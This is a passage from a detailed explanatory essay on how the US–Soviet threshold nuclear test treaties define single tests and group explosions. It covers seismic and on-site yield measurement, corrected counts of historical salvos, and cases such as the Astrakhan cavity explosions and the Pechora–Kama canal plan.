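The treaty document that President George Bush sent to the Senate with the new protocols may contain an official reason, since such documents normally include an article-by-article analysis. Another likely source is *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaties* (1990), the report of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, which is formally responsible for reviewing treaties.

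Archambeau's statement comes closest to explaining these limits, although he wrote as an outside expert. Seismologists usually estimate yield from vibrations at or below one cycle per second. According to Archambeau, explosions within the circle and the 0.1-second interval produce a combined signal at these frequencies, so the estimate reflects their total yield. That is a good reason to count them as one test, but it does not explain why the limit is 0.1 second in particular, since a single wave at one cycle per second lasts ten times as long.

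Archambeau also wrongly described two kilometres as the circle's radius rather than its diameter. That would make the circle four kilometres across, large enough to hold the triangle of three shafts that does not fit in the real one. His argument about low frequencies evidently did not depend on the exact size.

The negotiators may have picked convenient round numbers that were small enough for the purpose. J. Carson Mark, writing to the Intelligence Committee from Los Alamos, took a similar view of the 150 kt yield limit. He called it "an obviously arbitrary number of no intrinsic importance" and said its only purpose in the treaty was to indicate the class of weapons to be restricted.

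## How measuring instruments shaped the windows

Distant seismometers can measure only the total yield of a group explosion. At a White House briefing on the day President Ford signed the peaceful explosions treaty, Fred Iklé gave this as the reason for on-site measurement. This limitation largely explains the five-second, 40-kilometre window for groups, but explains the much smaller window for weapon tests less well.

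### Why distant seismometers merge explosions

Seismologists mostly used the P wave, the first wave to arrive from an explosion. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, compare it to a pulse of sound moving through air. The P wave travels through hard rock near the surface at about 6 km per second, and faster deeper down. Rapid vibrations fade along the way, so the wave that reaches a seismometer thousands of kilometres away vibrates slowly, typically taking about a second per cycle.

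Suppose two equal explosions go off at the same place 0.1 second apart. When the second wave arrives, the first has completed only a tenth of a cycle. The two waves rise and fall almost together, so the seismometer records what looks like one wave, nearly twice as high.

When two equal, steady waves of period *T* arrive a time *t* apart, the combined wave is 2 cos(π*t*/*T*) times as high as one alone. For a one-second period, this factor is 1.90 at a delay of 0.1 seconds, 1.62 at 0.2 seconds, and zero at 0.5 seconds, when the crests of one wave meet the troughs of the other. Real P waves are short, uneven bursts and do not cancel completely, but a delay of about half a second can still make the combined reading too low.

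Distance between the explosions also produces a delay. If two devices explode at the same instant, a station in line with them receives the wave from the nearer one first. The delay is shorter than the time a wave would take to travel from one explosion site to the other, because waves that reach distant stations start out steeply downward. For stations 3,000 to 10,000 km away, standard travel times give a delay of roughly two to three seconds for explosions 40 km apart, and about 0.1 second for explosions two kilometres apart. A station equally far from both explosions receives both waves at the same time.

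### One 150 kt explosion or two

Seismologists convert a P wave into a yield in two steps, which van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, set out. They begin by calculating the magnitude at each station:

*m* = log(*A*/*T*) + *C*

Here *A* is the largest swing of the ground, from peak to trough, in the first few seconds of the P wave. It is measured in nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. *T* is the period of the wave in seconds, and *C* corrects for the distance to the station. After averaging the results from many stations, they find the yield *Y* in kilotons from a second formula:

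*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y* + bias correction

The constants *a* and *b* come from past explosions of known yield, and the US government kept its own values secret. The bias correction allows for differences in the rock beneath each test site, and it can be large. When American analysts applied the Nevada formula to an 80 kt explosion in Alaska in 1965, they got 300 kt.

Two 150 kt explosions fired at once in the same kind of rock, far enough apart that neither disturbs the other, produce ground motion with twice the amplitude of one. This adds log 2, or about 0.30, to the magnitude. If *b* were exactly 1, the second formula would give the true total of 300 kt, but if *b* were 0.75, it would give about 380 kt. A total estimated from a distant seismometer's reading is therefore approximate even without measurement error, and the same reading could equally come from one very large device.

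In the 1970s, American officials said their seismic estimates had a "factor of two" uncertainty, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150 kt explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kt. If a pair of such explosions counts as 300 kt, 95 percent of its measurements would fall between 150 and 600 kt, so the two ranges overlap heavily. Suppose an analyst knows that every device has a yield of 150 kt and guesses "one explosion" for readings below 212 kt, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, and "two" for readings above it. The analyst would still be wrong about one time in six.

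Combining different types of seismic wave reduces the uncertainty in the total yield of a group explosion, but does not give the yield of each device. If *Z* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of *K*, their combined factor is *K* raised to the power 1/√*Z*, so three methods with a factor of two give a factor of about 1.5. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on science, reported in its *Executive Summary* (1988) that seismologists could achieve a factor of 1.3 at the Nevada site.

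### Which intervals a distant seismometer can separate

Explosions 0.1 second apart appear as one on an ordinary distant recording because the delay is only a tenth of the wave's period. This agrees with Archambeau's view that explosions within the weapon-test window produce a single combined signal at low frequencies.

Faster seismic vibrations carry more detail. Quarry operators often fire a large blast as a series of bursts about 0.2 seconds apart, lasting about a second in all. The *Executive Summary* cites work suggesting that this leaves a recognisable signature in seismic recordings. A 0.2-second spacing is therefore detectable in some conditions, but the signature does not give the yield of each burst. The summary also warns that a chemical blast may leave no such signature, so its absence does not rule one out.

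When two explosions are two seconds apart, about two cycles of the first wave pass before the second wave begins. A seismologist could probably detect a second explosion of similar size at that interval. Measuring it would be harder, because its wave would start before the first had died away, and both would fall within the opening seconds from which analysts read the magnitude.

Two similar explosions five seconds apart should usually be separable, since the strongest part of the first P wave has normally passed before the second arrives. Van der Vink and Paine illustrate a typical magnitude measurement with a recording about six seconds long. These judgements about two and five seconds are based on the shape of the wave, not on trials with nuclear explosions at those intervals.

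The relative size of two explosions also affects whether instruments can detect both. The *Executive Summary* describes a Soviet explosion of about half a kiloton that followed a large earthquake by about a minute. The earthquake completely hid the explosion on the usual low-frequency recording in Norway. Analysts found the explosion by filtering the recording to keep only higher frequencies, which were stronger in the explosion's signal than in the earthquake's. A filter would help less with two nuclear explosions because their signals are more alike, so a tiny explosion might go undetected even if it came well over five seconds after a huge one.

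### Measuring beside the device

The on-site method avoids this problem by measuring the shock wave before it has travelled far enough to mix with another. The American version is called CORRTEX. For a weapon test, the crew drills a second hole about ten metres from the device and lowers an electrical cable into it. For a peaceful explosion, the cable goes into the same hole as the explosive. The crew then packs the hole with material of known density so that the shock wave moves through it predictably.

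The shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits each section in turn, while a recorder on the surface tracks the remaining length over a few thousandths of a second. Analysts then estimate the yield with a formula based on earlier tests in similar rock.

Van der Vink and Paine report that a one-metre error in the distance between the device and the cable changes the method's estimate by about 50 kt for yields near 150 kt. Results also depend on which few milliseconds of data the analysts use. For a 62 kt American test in granite, a 4.5-millisecond stretch gave estimates from 45 to 175 kt, while a better-chosen 3.7-millisecond stretch gave estimates from 45 to 75 kt.

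The Reagan administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for CORRTEX, the same as the seismic figure for Nevada. The *Executive Summary* concluded that seismic methods could match that figure at Soviet sites too, if the two countries calibrated those sites with explosions of known yield. The CORRTEX cable was therefore not much more accurate than seismic methods for a single explosion, but it had an advantage in group explosions because it could measure each device separately.

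### Keeping neighbouring shock waves apart

A cable can do this only if it survives long enough. If a neighbouring device explodes too early or too close, its shock wave reaches the cable before the measurement is finished. The recorder then tracks the wrong shock wave or loses the cable.

For groups above 150 kt, the 1976 protocol to the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* dealt with this by formula. If the explosives were in separate holes, the distance *D* in metres between any explosive and another explosive's sensors had to be at least 10 times the cube root of the larger yield in kilotons. The interval between the two explosions, in milliseconds, could be no more than one-sixth of the distance beyond that minimum:

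longest interval = (*D* − 10 × ∛*Y*) / 6

The cube root of 150 is about 5.3, so the minimum distance for two 150 kt explosives is about 53 metres. If *D* is 353 metres, it exceeds the minimum by 300 metres, and the longest interval is about 50 milliseconds. If *D* is 53 metres, the longest interval is zero, so the two must explode together.

The protocol does not explain the formula, but the reasoning behind it can be reconstructed. One-sixth of a millisecond per metre corresponds to a speed of 6 km per second, which is normal for a P wave in hard rock. Both shock waves start out faster than this. If the yields are equal, each wave takes the same time to cover its first 53 metres, where the measurement takes place. The wave from the first explosion then takes about 50 milliseconds to travel the remaining 300 metres to the second device's sensors. The second device can therefore explode up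 to 50 milliseconds after the first, and its measurement will still be finished before that wave arrives.

This formula restricts some groups more tightly than the five-second limit in the treaty's definition. Three 60 kt charges in a row, 10 km apart and fired at three-second intervals, form a group of 180 kt, but the formula allows only about 1.7 seconds between neighbours. Two 150 kt explosives must be about 30 km apart before it allows the full five seconds. Taken literally, the formula applies even at distances where the shock wave has weakened into an ordinary tremor that would hardly damage a cable.

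The distance between explosives in the same hole still had to be at least 10 times the cube root of the larger yield, but the protocol set a minimum time between firings instead of a maximum. The crew had to fire the explosive farthest from the entrance first, then wait at least as many milliseconds as the cube root of the largest yield in the hole, in kilotons, or about 5.3 milliseconds for 150 kt.

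The deepest explosive goes first because its cable runs past all the others on its way to the surface, and a shallower explosion would cut it. The wait gives the recorder time to collect the deep measurement before the next explosion destroys the cable. The crew could not wait much longer because the explosives are only 53 metres apart, and the first shock wave would reach the next device in less than about 9 milliseconds.

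In 1990 the two governments dropped these formulas. The new protocol to the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* requires the host to choose positions, a firing order and intervals that prevent any explosion from interfering with the measurement of another. If the engineering project makes that impossible for a group of 150 kt or less, the two sides must agree on another way to verify the group before the crew puts the explosives in place.

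The same protocol allows observers to time each explosion from the electromagnetic pulse it sends through their measuring cables. This was a useful independent check on whether explosions fell inside the five-second window.

For weapon tests, the 1990 protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* uses fixed distances instead, such as the 50-metre minimum between neighbouring canisters. Under the old formula, a 125 kt explosive would need at least 50 metres, so this distance is enough for nearly any lawful test with several canisters, whose combined yield may not exceed 150 kt.

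### Counting the explosions in a group

Cables measure only the devices that the host has declared. A secret device has no cable, and in a very large group the distant seismometers would probably miss it too. Adding 150 kt to a group of 1,350 kt raises the total by 11 percent, which is too small to detect when the yield estimate is uncertain by a factor of two.

Iklé described a related trick at the White House briefing when a reporter asked about the rule limiting small charges in groups above 500 kt. He said that the yields of many small explosions would be uncertain, and the host could use the resulting "artificial deficit" to hide a large weapon test. For example, if a state declared twelve charges of 50 kt but each released only 35 kt, it could add an undeclared 180 kt device and the total measured from abroad would still match the declared 600 kt. The rule keeps the possible deficit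 small by allowing no more than five charges of 50 kt or less.

The local seismic network was another safeguard, and the 1990 protocol gives its purpose as identifying the number of individual explosions in a group. The two protocols set these terms:

| | 1976 protocol | 1990 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Planned group yield that allows a network | Over 500 kt | Over 150 kt, if the other side also uses the hydrodynamic method |
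| Maximum number of stations | Number of explosives plus five | Number of explosives plus eight |
| Maximum for ten explosives | 15 | 18 |
| Where the stations may go | At agreed places within 15 km of a point directly above an explosive | The same |

Nearby stations can separate explosions whose signals merge at a distant station, because they record rapid vibrations before these fade and each station is at different distances from the explosions. If two devices 6 km apart explode at the same instant, a station beside the first records its wave almost immediately and the other wave about a second later. A station beside the second records them in the reverse order. Analysts can compare the arrival times with the declared positions and intervals, and a wave that fits none of the declared explosions suggests a secret one.

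A secret device in the same hole as a declared one would be harder to find this way, since both waves would come from almost the same place. For this case the treaty relied on observers, who had the right at group explosions above 150 kt to watch the crew place each explosive and fill the hole.

### How well the windows match the instruments

These arrangements suggest a principle for defining a single event under a limit. Explosions that the usual instrument cannot separate are grouped together, and a closer instrument is used to examine them individually when their total yield is large enough to matter. Paul Warnke, who succeeded Iklé at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, described the second step in 1977 when he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the right to on-site inspection began only at a size that created a verification problem.

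The group window fits the principle fairly well. Five seconds covers roughly the part of the P wave that analysts used to measure magnitude, and waves from explosions 40 km apart can reach a distant station within two or three seconds of each other. Iklé's explanation and the American briefing paper both support this reading. The fit is loose, though, because two similar explosions 4.9 seconds apart would probably show up separately, while a small one six seconds after a large one might not. Missing the small explosion does little harm under a yield limit, because one small enough to be hidden in the later part of another's signal is unlikely to exceed 150 kt.

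On-site measurement works only if the host arranges the explosions to suit the measuring cables, so the treaty needed rules on spacing and timing as well as a right to bring instruments.

The weapon-test window poorly matches the limits of a distant seismometer. Two 100 kt explosions half a second apart at the same test site count as two tests, although an ordinary distant recording would merge them. The protocol's two-second rule covers most of this gap. A second explosion of similar size should become visible at a separation of about two seconds, so the rule reflects the instrument's limits better than the definition of a test does.

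The figures of 0.1 second and two kilometres may indicate only when a distant seismometer gives a reliable total. With a delay of 0.1 second, two equal waves with a one-second period still combine to 95 percent of their full height. A distance of two kilometres adds a similar delay. Within these limits, the verifying party can treat the reading as the yield of the whole test without knowing exactly when each canister exploded. With longer delays, the waves begin to cancel and the total becomes less reliable.

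The 0.1-second figure does not come from on-site measurement. By the 1976 formula, two 75 kt explosives 50 metres apart could be fired at most about one millisecond apart, while at distances over about 640 metres the cables would allow more than 0.1 second. The seismic explanation is more plausible, but its support comes from arithmetic and from Archambeau, who was not one of the negotiators.

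## Counting past tests by the treaty definition

Governments and researchers also apply the 1990 definition to earlier tests. Devices fired in a salvo then count as one test if they exploded inside the protocol's two-kilometre circle and within 0.1 seconds. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) lists 1,054 American tests with 1,149 detonations. The Russian government's 1996 catalogue lists 715 Soviet tests. Norris and Cochran's *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* gives a total of 969 detonations for those tests.

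### Checking the salvo figures

A salvo counts as one test but contains more than one detonation. A salvo of three devices, for example, adds two more detonations than tests. The number of devices fired in salvos is therefore the total surplus of detonations over tests plus the number of salvos. The American surplus is 95 and there were 63 salvos, so the salvos contained 158 devices, as Norris and Cochran report.

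Their Soviet figures contain two mistakes. They give 254 detonations for 145 salvos, but 254 is only the surplus of 969 devices over 715 tests. Adding back one device for each of the 145 salvos gives 399 devices.

They also list only three salvos of three devices, which leaves the breakdown 30 salvos short of the total. The salvos of all other sizes number 112 and contain 300 devices. That leaves 33 salvos and 99 devices, which is exactly three devices each, so "three" is almost certainly a misprint for 33.

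Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program* gives a separate count by seismologists, who used a fuller Russian edition of the catalogue and found 36 salvos of three devices. Their count supports the correction but does not match it exactly.

| Devices in the salvo | American salvos | Soviet salvos (corrected figures) | Soviet salvos (seismologists' count) |
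|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 85 | 83 |
| 3 | 14 | 33 | 36 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All salvos | 63 | 145 | 144 |
| Devices in salvos | 158 | 399 | 396 |

The seismologists count 967 devices in all Soviet tests, two fewer than 969. The higher figure is probably right, because it matches the Russian catalogue's own breakdown by purpose. The Nuclear Weapon Archive website reproduces that breakdown as 796 devices for military purposes and 173 for peaceful ones.

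One of the two missing devices seems to have been used in a peaceful explosion. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory lists peaceful explosions with a total of 134 devices, but the official figure is 135. If the seismologists recorded one two-device salvo as a single explosion, that would explain both the missing device and the missing salvo.

### The eight-device test of October 1990

On 24 October 1990 the Soviet Union fired eight devices in one tunnel on Novaya Zemlya. This was its last nuclear test, and the Russian catalogue counts it as a single test, number 715. Only one earlier Soviet test, in August 1975, used as many devices.

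*A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) gives a total yield of 70 kt for the site in 1990. This salvo was the only test there that year, so it produced all 70 kt. The average was just under 9 kt per device, less than the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The paper gives a seismic magnitude of 5.61, while IRIS (2001), an American seismology consortium, gives 5.70.

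The salvo took place after the two governments signed the 1990 protocol but seven weeks before it took effect. Under the protocol, a planned yield of 70 kt would have entitled the United States to measure the explosion in each canister on site.

The eight devices probably fitted in the two-kilometre circle, since they shared a tunnel, and even the tunnel for a much larger test on Novaya Zemlya in 1973 was only 1,223 metres long. The timing is harder to check because the Russian catalogue gives no firing times, and a distant seismometer would record explosions a few tenths of a second apart as one. Counting the eight as one test therefore means taking the Russian government's word that they all went off within 0.1 seconds. By contrast, six devices that the Soviet Union fired at five-minute intervals in September 1983 count as six tests.

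### How consistently the two governments count

Both limits affect the Soviet total. Before 1997 many authors counted 42 underground tests on Novaya Zemlya, but the official number is now 39. Khalturin and colleagues trace the difference to three occasions, in 1967, 1969 and 1980, when crews fired devices in two tunnels at once. Earlier authors had counted each occasion as two tests, whereas the Russian list counts it as one.

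Simultaneous explosions can also count as separate tests because of the distance limit. In October 1966 the Soviet Union fired devices at the same time in two Novaya Zemlya tunnels more than 2 km apart, and in October 1975 it did the same in two shafts 22 km apart. The Russian list counts each pair as two tests, as the definition requires.

Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory identified 17 pairs of explosions at Semipalatinsk that went off within about ten seconds of each other but appear as separate tests in the Russian list. In most pairs, Western seismologists detected only one of the two explosions, so a count based on foreign recordings would have missed tests in the official total.

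On 30 January 1974, Western agencies recorded two explosions 4.4 seconds apart at Semipalatinsk. The Russian list counts them as one test, although the treaty limit is 0.1 seconds. If the recordings are right, a strict count would add one test to the Soviet total. Other errors could be hard to find because the list doesn't give times or coordinates for the explosions.

Norris and Cochran write that both countries define an underground test in the treaty's terms, but the American total does not follow the definition consistently. The U.S. Department of Energy says it has not reclassified old tests to fit the definition. Huron Landing and Diamond Ace, which were detonated simultaneously on 23 September 1982, still count as two tests because the government had announced them separately. The department says they would now count as one test with two detonations. Merging them would reduce the American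 total to 1,053 tests but leave the number of detonations at 1,149.

The American list is also too imprecise to settle every close case. It gives times to a hundredth of a second where that information survives and otherwise enters zeros. The department notes that firing systems could delay a detonation by up to 150 milliseconds, longer than the 100 milliseconds the treaty allows for a single test. Two shots planned for the same instant could therefore have gone off more than 100 milliseconds apart without the list showing it.

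The treaty definition covers only underground explosions at weapon test sites, so it excludes much of both the Soviet and American totals. The Soviet total includes 219 tests in the atmosphere, in space or in water, and 117 peaceful explosions away from the weapon test sites. The American total includes 215 tests in the atmosphere or under water. One of the 63 American salvos, with three devices, took place in Colorado, so the relevant rule would be the one for peaceful group explosions.

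Other counting choices can matter as much as the time limit. The American list includes every detonation regardless of yield, and some of its 88 safety experiments released no nuclear energy. The Russian list generally leaves out experiments that released no more than about a ton of TNT equivalent. Khalturin and colleagues report 89 such Soviet experiments before 1990. Counting them as tests would raise the Soviet total to about 800.

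Bergkvist and Ferm (2000), in *Nuclear Explosions 1945-1998*, give an American total of 1,032 instead of 1,054. Their figure is lower because they assign 24 joint tests in Nevada to Britain and add the two bombs dropped on Japan, not because of how they group explosions.

### India and Pakistan in May 1998

India announced that it had fired three devices on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May, all at its Pokhran site in the Rajasthan desert. Pakistan announced five on 28 May at Ras Koh in Baluchistan and one on 30 May in the Kharan desert, about 100 km away. Bergkvist and Ferm count one test for each of these days, which gives each country two tests.

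Each country conducted at least two tests under the treaty definition, because explosions two days apart cannot fall within the same 0.1-second window. Pakistan's two locations would also be too far apart to count as one test.

It is harder to establish whether each day's explosions were a single test. If two of India's shafts on 11 May were more than two kilometres apart, or its first and last explosions more than 0.1 seconds apart, there were at least two tests that day. An announcement that the devices went off "simultaneously" would not prove that they exploded within 0.1 seconds, because people use that word for much longer intervals.

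Bergkvist and Ferm say they lacked the precise data to decide whether India's explosions on 11 May were one test or two, and they list one on the information available. They also count India's explosions on 13 May and Pakistan's five on 28 May as one test each, but give no shaft distances or firing intervals. The usual count for 1998 therefore follows the treaty's convention, but Bergkvist and Ferm do not show that the explosions met its limits. If none did, India conducted five tests and Pakistan six.

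Neither country was a party to the threshold treaty, so its definition did not bind them and the treaty did not require them to report where and when each device went off. The number of devices also comes from their own announcements, which distant seismometers could not reliably confirm.

How India's and Pakistan's records compare depends on whether tests or devices are counted. In May 1998 each country conducted two tests, but Pakistan announced one more device than India. With India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, included, India has conducted three tests and Pakistan two, using six devices each.

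### What the choice of unit changes

The United States conducted 47 percent more tests than the Soviet Union but fired only 19 percent more devices. The gap is smaller for devices because about one Soviet test in five was a salvo, compared with one American test in seventeen.

Firing a salvo of several devices in one tunnel gave the weapon designers more results for the same digging. According to Khalturin and colleagues, Soviet crews normally extended a test tunnel by about 100 metres a month, so a 1,200-metre tunnel took about a year. Most of these salvos came long before the 1990 definition, so it cannot have been the motive.

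The unit also affects claims about restraint. A state can appear to meet the threshold treaty's duty to minimise testing by putting more devices into each test. The figures from Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory make it possible to compare two periods at Semipalatinsk:

| Yearly average at Semipalatinsk | 1966–1976 | 1977–1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Devices | 16.4 | 22.2 |
| Total yield | 264 kt | 585 kt |

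The number of tests fell slightly, but the number of devices rose by about a third and the energy released more than doubled. A Soviet official could have cited the first row as evidence of restraint, and an American critic could have disputed that using the other two.

On Novaya Zemlya, however, there were 20 underground tests before the 150 kt limit took effect in March 1976 and 19 after it. The number of tests barely changed, but their total yield fell by more than 90 percent, from 23.8 Mt to 1.9 Mt.

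Regrouping explosions does not change the number of devices a state has tested or the energy they released. The October 1990 salvo involved eight devices and released 70 kt, whether it counts as one test or eight. Norris and Cochran estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union each released about 38 Mt in tests after 1963, the United States in about 700 tests and the Soviet Union in about 500.

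The record for the largest Soviet underground explosion may depend on whether tests or individual devices are counted. The largest test, on 12 September 1973, released about 4.2 Mt from four devices. Khalturin and colleagues suggest that the largest of the four could have yielded anywhere from about 3 to 3.7 Mt, so it may have been smaller than the single 3.5 Mt device the Soviet Union fired six weeks later. The two tests had almost identical seismic magnitudes, 6.97 and 6.98.

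## What spacing explosions apart does and does not achieve

The treaty windows block two kinds of cheating. A state cannot fire two 150 kt devices at the same instant in neighbouring shafts and call them two lawful tests, because the 1990 protocol counts them as one 300 kt test. It also cannot easily hide an oversized device among smaller engineering charges, because the peaceful explosions treaty requires a way to measure each charge in a large group.

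Both windows are short, however. A state that fires the same two 150 kt devices a minute apart has conducted two lawful tests, and even the two-second rule for larger weapon tests does not apply. Away from the test sites, the same pair would be two lawful peaceful explosions. How much this matters depends on what each limit is for.

### Two weapon tests a minute apart

The argument that this gap does little harm to the weapon limit has three premises:

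1. The limit exists to stop a state from proving a weapon above 150 kt, which means showing by a test that the design works.
2. To prove such a weapon, the state must explode it at or near its full yield.
3. Two 150 kt explosions a minute apart provide evidence about two 150 kt devices, but not about a 300 kt device.

If all three are true, splitting gives a state nothing that the negotiators wanted to deny it.

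NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, supports the first premise by describing the threshold as a limit on the power of new nuclear weapons. The Soviet record also fits this premise. In 1972 the Soviet military opened a site for very large tests at Chernaya Bay, at the southern end of Novaya Zemlya. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) states that the 150 kt limit removed the need for this site and that no tests took place there afterwards. Total yield on Novaya Zemlya fell sharply after March 1976, which shows that the Soviet Union did not make up for the lost megaton tests with long strings of 150 kt ones.

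The second premise is the weakest. Norris and Cochran note that the Soviet Union tested its largest bomb, in 1961, at about a third of its full yield. A state that trusted a similar reduction could learn something about a 450 kt weapon from one lawful test. It could also test parts of a weapon separately. Norris and Cochran count 453 of the 715 Soviet tests as below 20 kt and suggest that many were tests of primaries, the smaller first stages that set off two-stage weapons. But both methods work with a single explosion, so they weaken the yield limit whatever the time window is.

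The third premise is hard to dispute. Two tests a minute apart give designers much the same information as two tests a year apart, and the treaty plainly allows a second test the following year. One possible exception is a test of weapons effects, such as the strain that ground shock puts on a bunker. Two devices fired together might imitate a bigger explosion, but if they were fired a minute apart, they would shake the bunker twice without shaking it any harder.

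A critic could object that spacing explosions apart does not stop total yield and the number of tests from growing. Ten 150 kt tests at one-minute intervals would release 1.5 Mt in nine minutes without breaking the yield limit. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* names the end of the nuclear arms race as a goal and commits both states to keep negotiating towards an end to underground weapon tests. Such a series would hardly serve those aims. The duty to keep tests "to a minimum" ought to prevent it, but that duty sets no figure, so the other state could not show that a numerical limit had been exceeded.

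This is a fair criticism of the treaty, but a longer window would not fix it. With a one-hour window, the state would have to wait an hour between tests but could still conduct thousands a year. The two governments would have needed an annual limit on yield or on the number of tests to restrain the total.

### A three-megaton row in two halves

Splitting is more of a problem for peaceful explosions, because the treaty limits a group's total yield to 1.5 Mt, even if each charge is lawful on its own.

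Soviet engineers wanted to build a canal to divert water from the north-flowing Pechora River into the Kama and on to the shrinking Caspian Sea. According to Nordyke, they proposed to dig the central 65 km with several hundred nuclear explosives, fired in groups of up to twenty with a combined yield of up to 3 Mt. Soviet negotiators repeatedly cited this canal as the reason for allowing groups with a combined yield above 150 kt.

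Suppose a crew lays out twenty charges of 150 kt each, for a total of 3 Mt. Fired together, they form one group at twice the limit. A six-second pause after the tenth charge would split them into two groups, each exactly at the limit. No charge may go off during the pause, because it could link the two halves into one group.

The *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* contains no rule against deliberately splitting a row of explosions into two groups. It sets up a Joint Consultative Commission, where either side could raise "situations which may be considered ambiguous", such as a split row, but it does not give the commission the power to declare two groups to be one.

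The requirement that the other side be able to measure each explosion would probably defeat the plan. *Summary of Nuclear-Excavation Applications*, by John Toman, an engineer at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, gives a formula for crater size in dry, hard rock. By this formula, a 150 kt charge digs a crater with a radius of about 200 metres. In a row of charges 200 metres apart, the tenth charge's crater would reach the eleventh charge's hole.

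The first shock wave would reach the eleventh charge within a few hundredths of a second, almost six seconds before that charge was due to explode. It would probably wreck the measuring cable, and perhaps the firing cable too. The second group would then be unlawful because nobody could measure it as the treaty requires. The cable formula in the 1976 protocol requires about 36 km between two 150 kt charges fired six seconds apart, which is too far apart to dig one continuous ditch.

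The crew could avoid the damage by firing the first half and waiting until the ground was safe before drilling the holes for the second. The 1976 rules would allow this. The aggregate limit therefore restricts how much a state can fire at once, but not over a whole project. This is good enough for preventing concealment, because each half would have its own observers, measuring cables and local seismic network. The 1990 protocol made such a plan harder by letting either government block the other's large group explosions.

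### Why a row of charges must go off together

A bolder way around the 1976 rules would be to separate every charge. Twenty 100 kt charges fired at six-second intervals would release 2 Mt in under two minutes but count as twenty individual explosions. Because none would exceed 100 kt, the other side would have no right to send observers. However, spacing the charges this way would ruin much of the excavation.

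The standard method, described in Nordyke's *Nuclear Excavation Technology*, is to place several explosives about one crater radius apart and fire them simultaneously, which produces a uniform channel about as wide and deep as a single crater. Placing the charges closer together makes the channel wider and deeper. Toman puts the gain at 25 to 40 percent and explains that neighbouring charges push on the same rock at the same time, so their effects add up and the rock moves faster.

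This is a large saving in yield, because crater dimensions grow only with the 3.4th root of yield. A single charge would need about 2.1 times the yield (1.25^3.4) to dig a crater 25 percent bigger, and about 3.1 times the yield to dig one 40 percent bigger.

In *Comparison of Craters from Rows of Charges Detonated Simultaneously* (1967), L. J. Vortman of Sandia Laboratories explains that firing a whole row of charges at once might shake nearby buildings too much, so engineers needed to know what they would lose by firing one charge at a time. To measure this, his team buried rows of seven 29 kg TNT charges at several depths and spacings, then fired some rows all at once and others charge by charge.

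In one pair of rows, the charges were 1.5 metres deep and 1.8 metres apart. The row fired simultaneously dug out 78 cubic metres, while the row fired one charge at a time dug out only 42. The first charge in that row made a crater of 11.5 cubic metres, and the next six added an average of about 5 each.

| Average for rows fired one charge at a time | Share of the figure for simultaneous rows |
|---|---|
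| Width | 83% |
| Average depth | 64% |
| Volume | 55% |

The main cause is backfill, since each new explosion throws earth into the crater beside it. When the charges are close together, the blast also breaks out sideways into the existing crater, where the ground offers less resistance, and drops more earth along the channel. Vortman found that wider spacing reduced the loss, but every row fired one charge at a time still left a smaller crater than its counterpart fired all at once.

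These were small chemical charges, and the team photographed the crater after each one, so the pauses were much longer than six seconds. The results therefore don't show exactly how much a pause of a few seconds would reduce the effectiveness of a nuclear row, but they do show why engineers would want a strong reason before separating the charges.

The nuclear trials followed the same approach. *Project Buggy* (Toman, 1969), an account of the first nuclear row experiment, describes five 1.1 kt explosives that an American team fired simultaneously in Nevada in March 1968. For the Soviet Taiga trial, on the route of the Pechora–Kama canal in 1971, engineers planned to fire three 15 kt charges simultaneously. The crater was about 700 metres long, but its wet slopes slid inwards and left it only 10 to 15 metres deep.

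One pause between two long sections does much less harm than a pause after every charge. Vortman cites earlier work showing that a row needs six or seven charges to get the full benefit of firing together, so two sections of ten would keep most of that benefit. American engineers planned their canals in sections. For a route through Colombia, Toman lists 115 charges in 17 salvos of 5 to 12 charges each, with a total yield of 105.6 Mt. The engineers expected to need only three or four days of suitable weather a year.

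No schedule could have made that canal lawful under the 1976 treaty, because the individual charges would have exceeded the 150 kt limit on an individual explosion. Toman estimated that cutting through ground about 270 metres high would take charges of 2.5 Mt each, even with the benefit of close spacing.

### Six explosions at Astrakhan

Some engineering jobs do not need simultaneous explosions. On 24 September 1983 the Soviet Union fired six 8.5 kt devices near Astrakhan at five-minute intervals, about 1,000 metres down in a thick layer of salt. Each device hollowed out a separate cavern for storing liquid from a nearby gas field, so the explosions did not have to reinforce one another.

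The six explosions at Astrakhan had a combined yield of 51 kt, just above the 50 kt level at which the 1976 protocol requires extra data about each explosive in a group. They were five minutes apart, and the limit for a group is five seconds, so they were six individual explosions of 8.5 kt each and the requirement would not have applied.

The crew had little reason to space the explosions to stay below the 50 kt level. The treaty was not yet in force, so the protocol did not oblige the Soviet Union to supply the data required at that level. Even if it had, avoiding the requirement would have brought little benefit. The six devices would have been far below the level at which observers could attend, even as a single group. As separate explosions, they would each have needed a basic notice giving the purpose, place, date, yield and type of rock.

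Nordyke gives a more convincing reason. Astrakhan, a city of more than 500,000 people, was about 40 km away, and there were smaller towns and factories nearby. The risk of damage from shaking limited the size of each explosion, while the gas field's storage needs determined how many there had to be. Several small explosions a few minutes apart could create the same storage space as one large explosion with less risk to buildings. Firing them on the same day also meant fewer evacuations and less disruption. This is Nordyke's interpretation and not a statement from the Soviet planners, but it fits the other explosions of this type:

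| Date | Gas field | Explosions | Interval | Sum of yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
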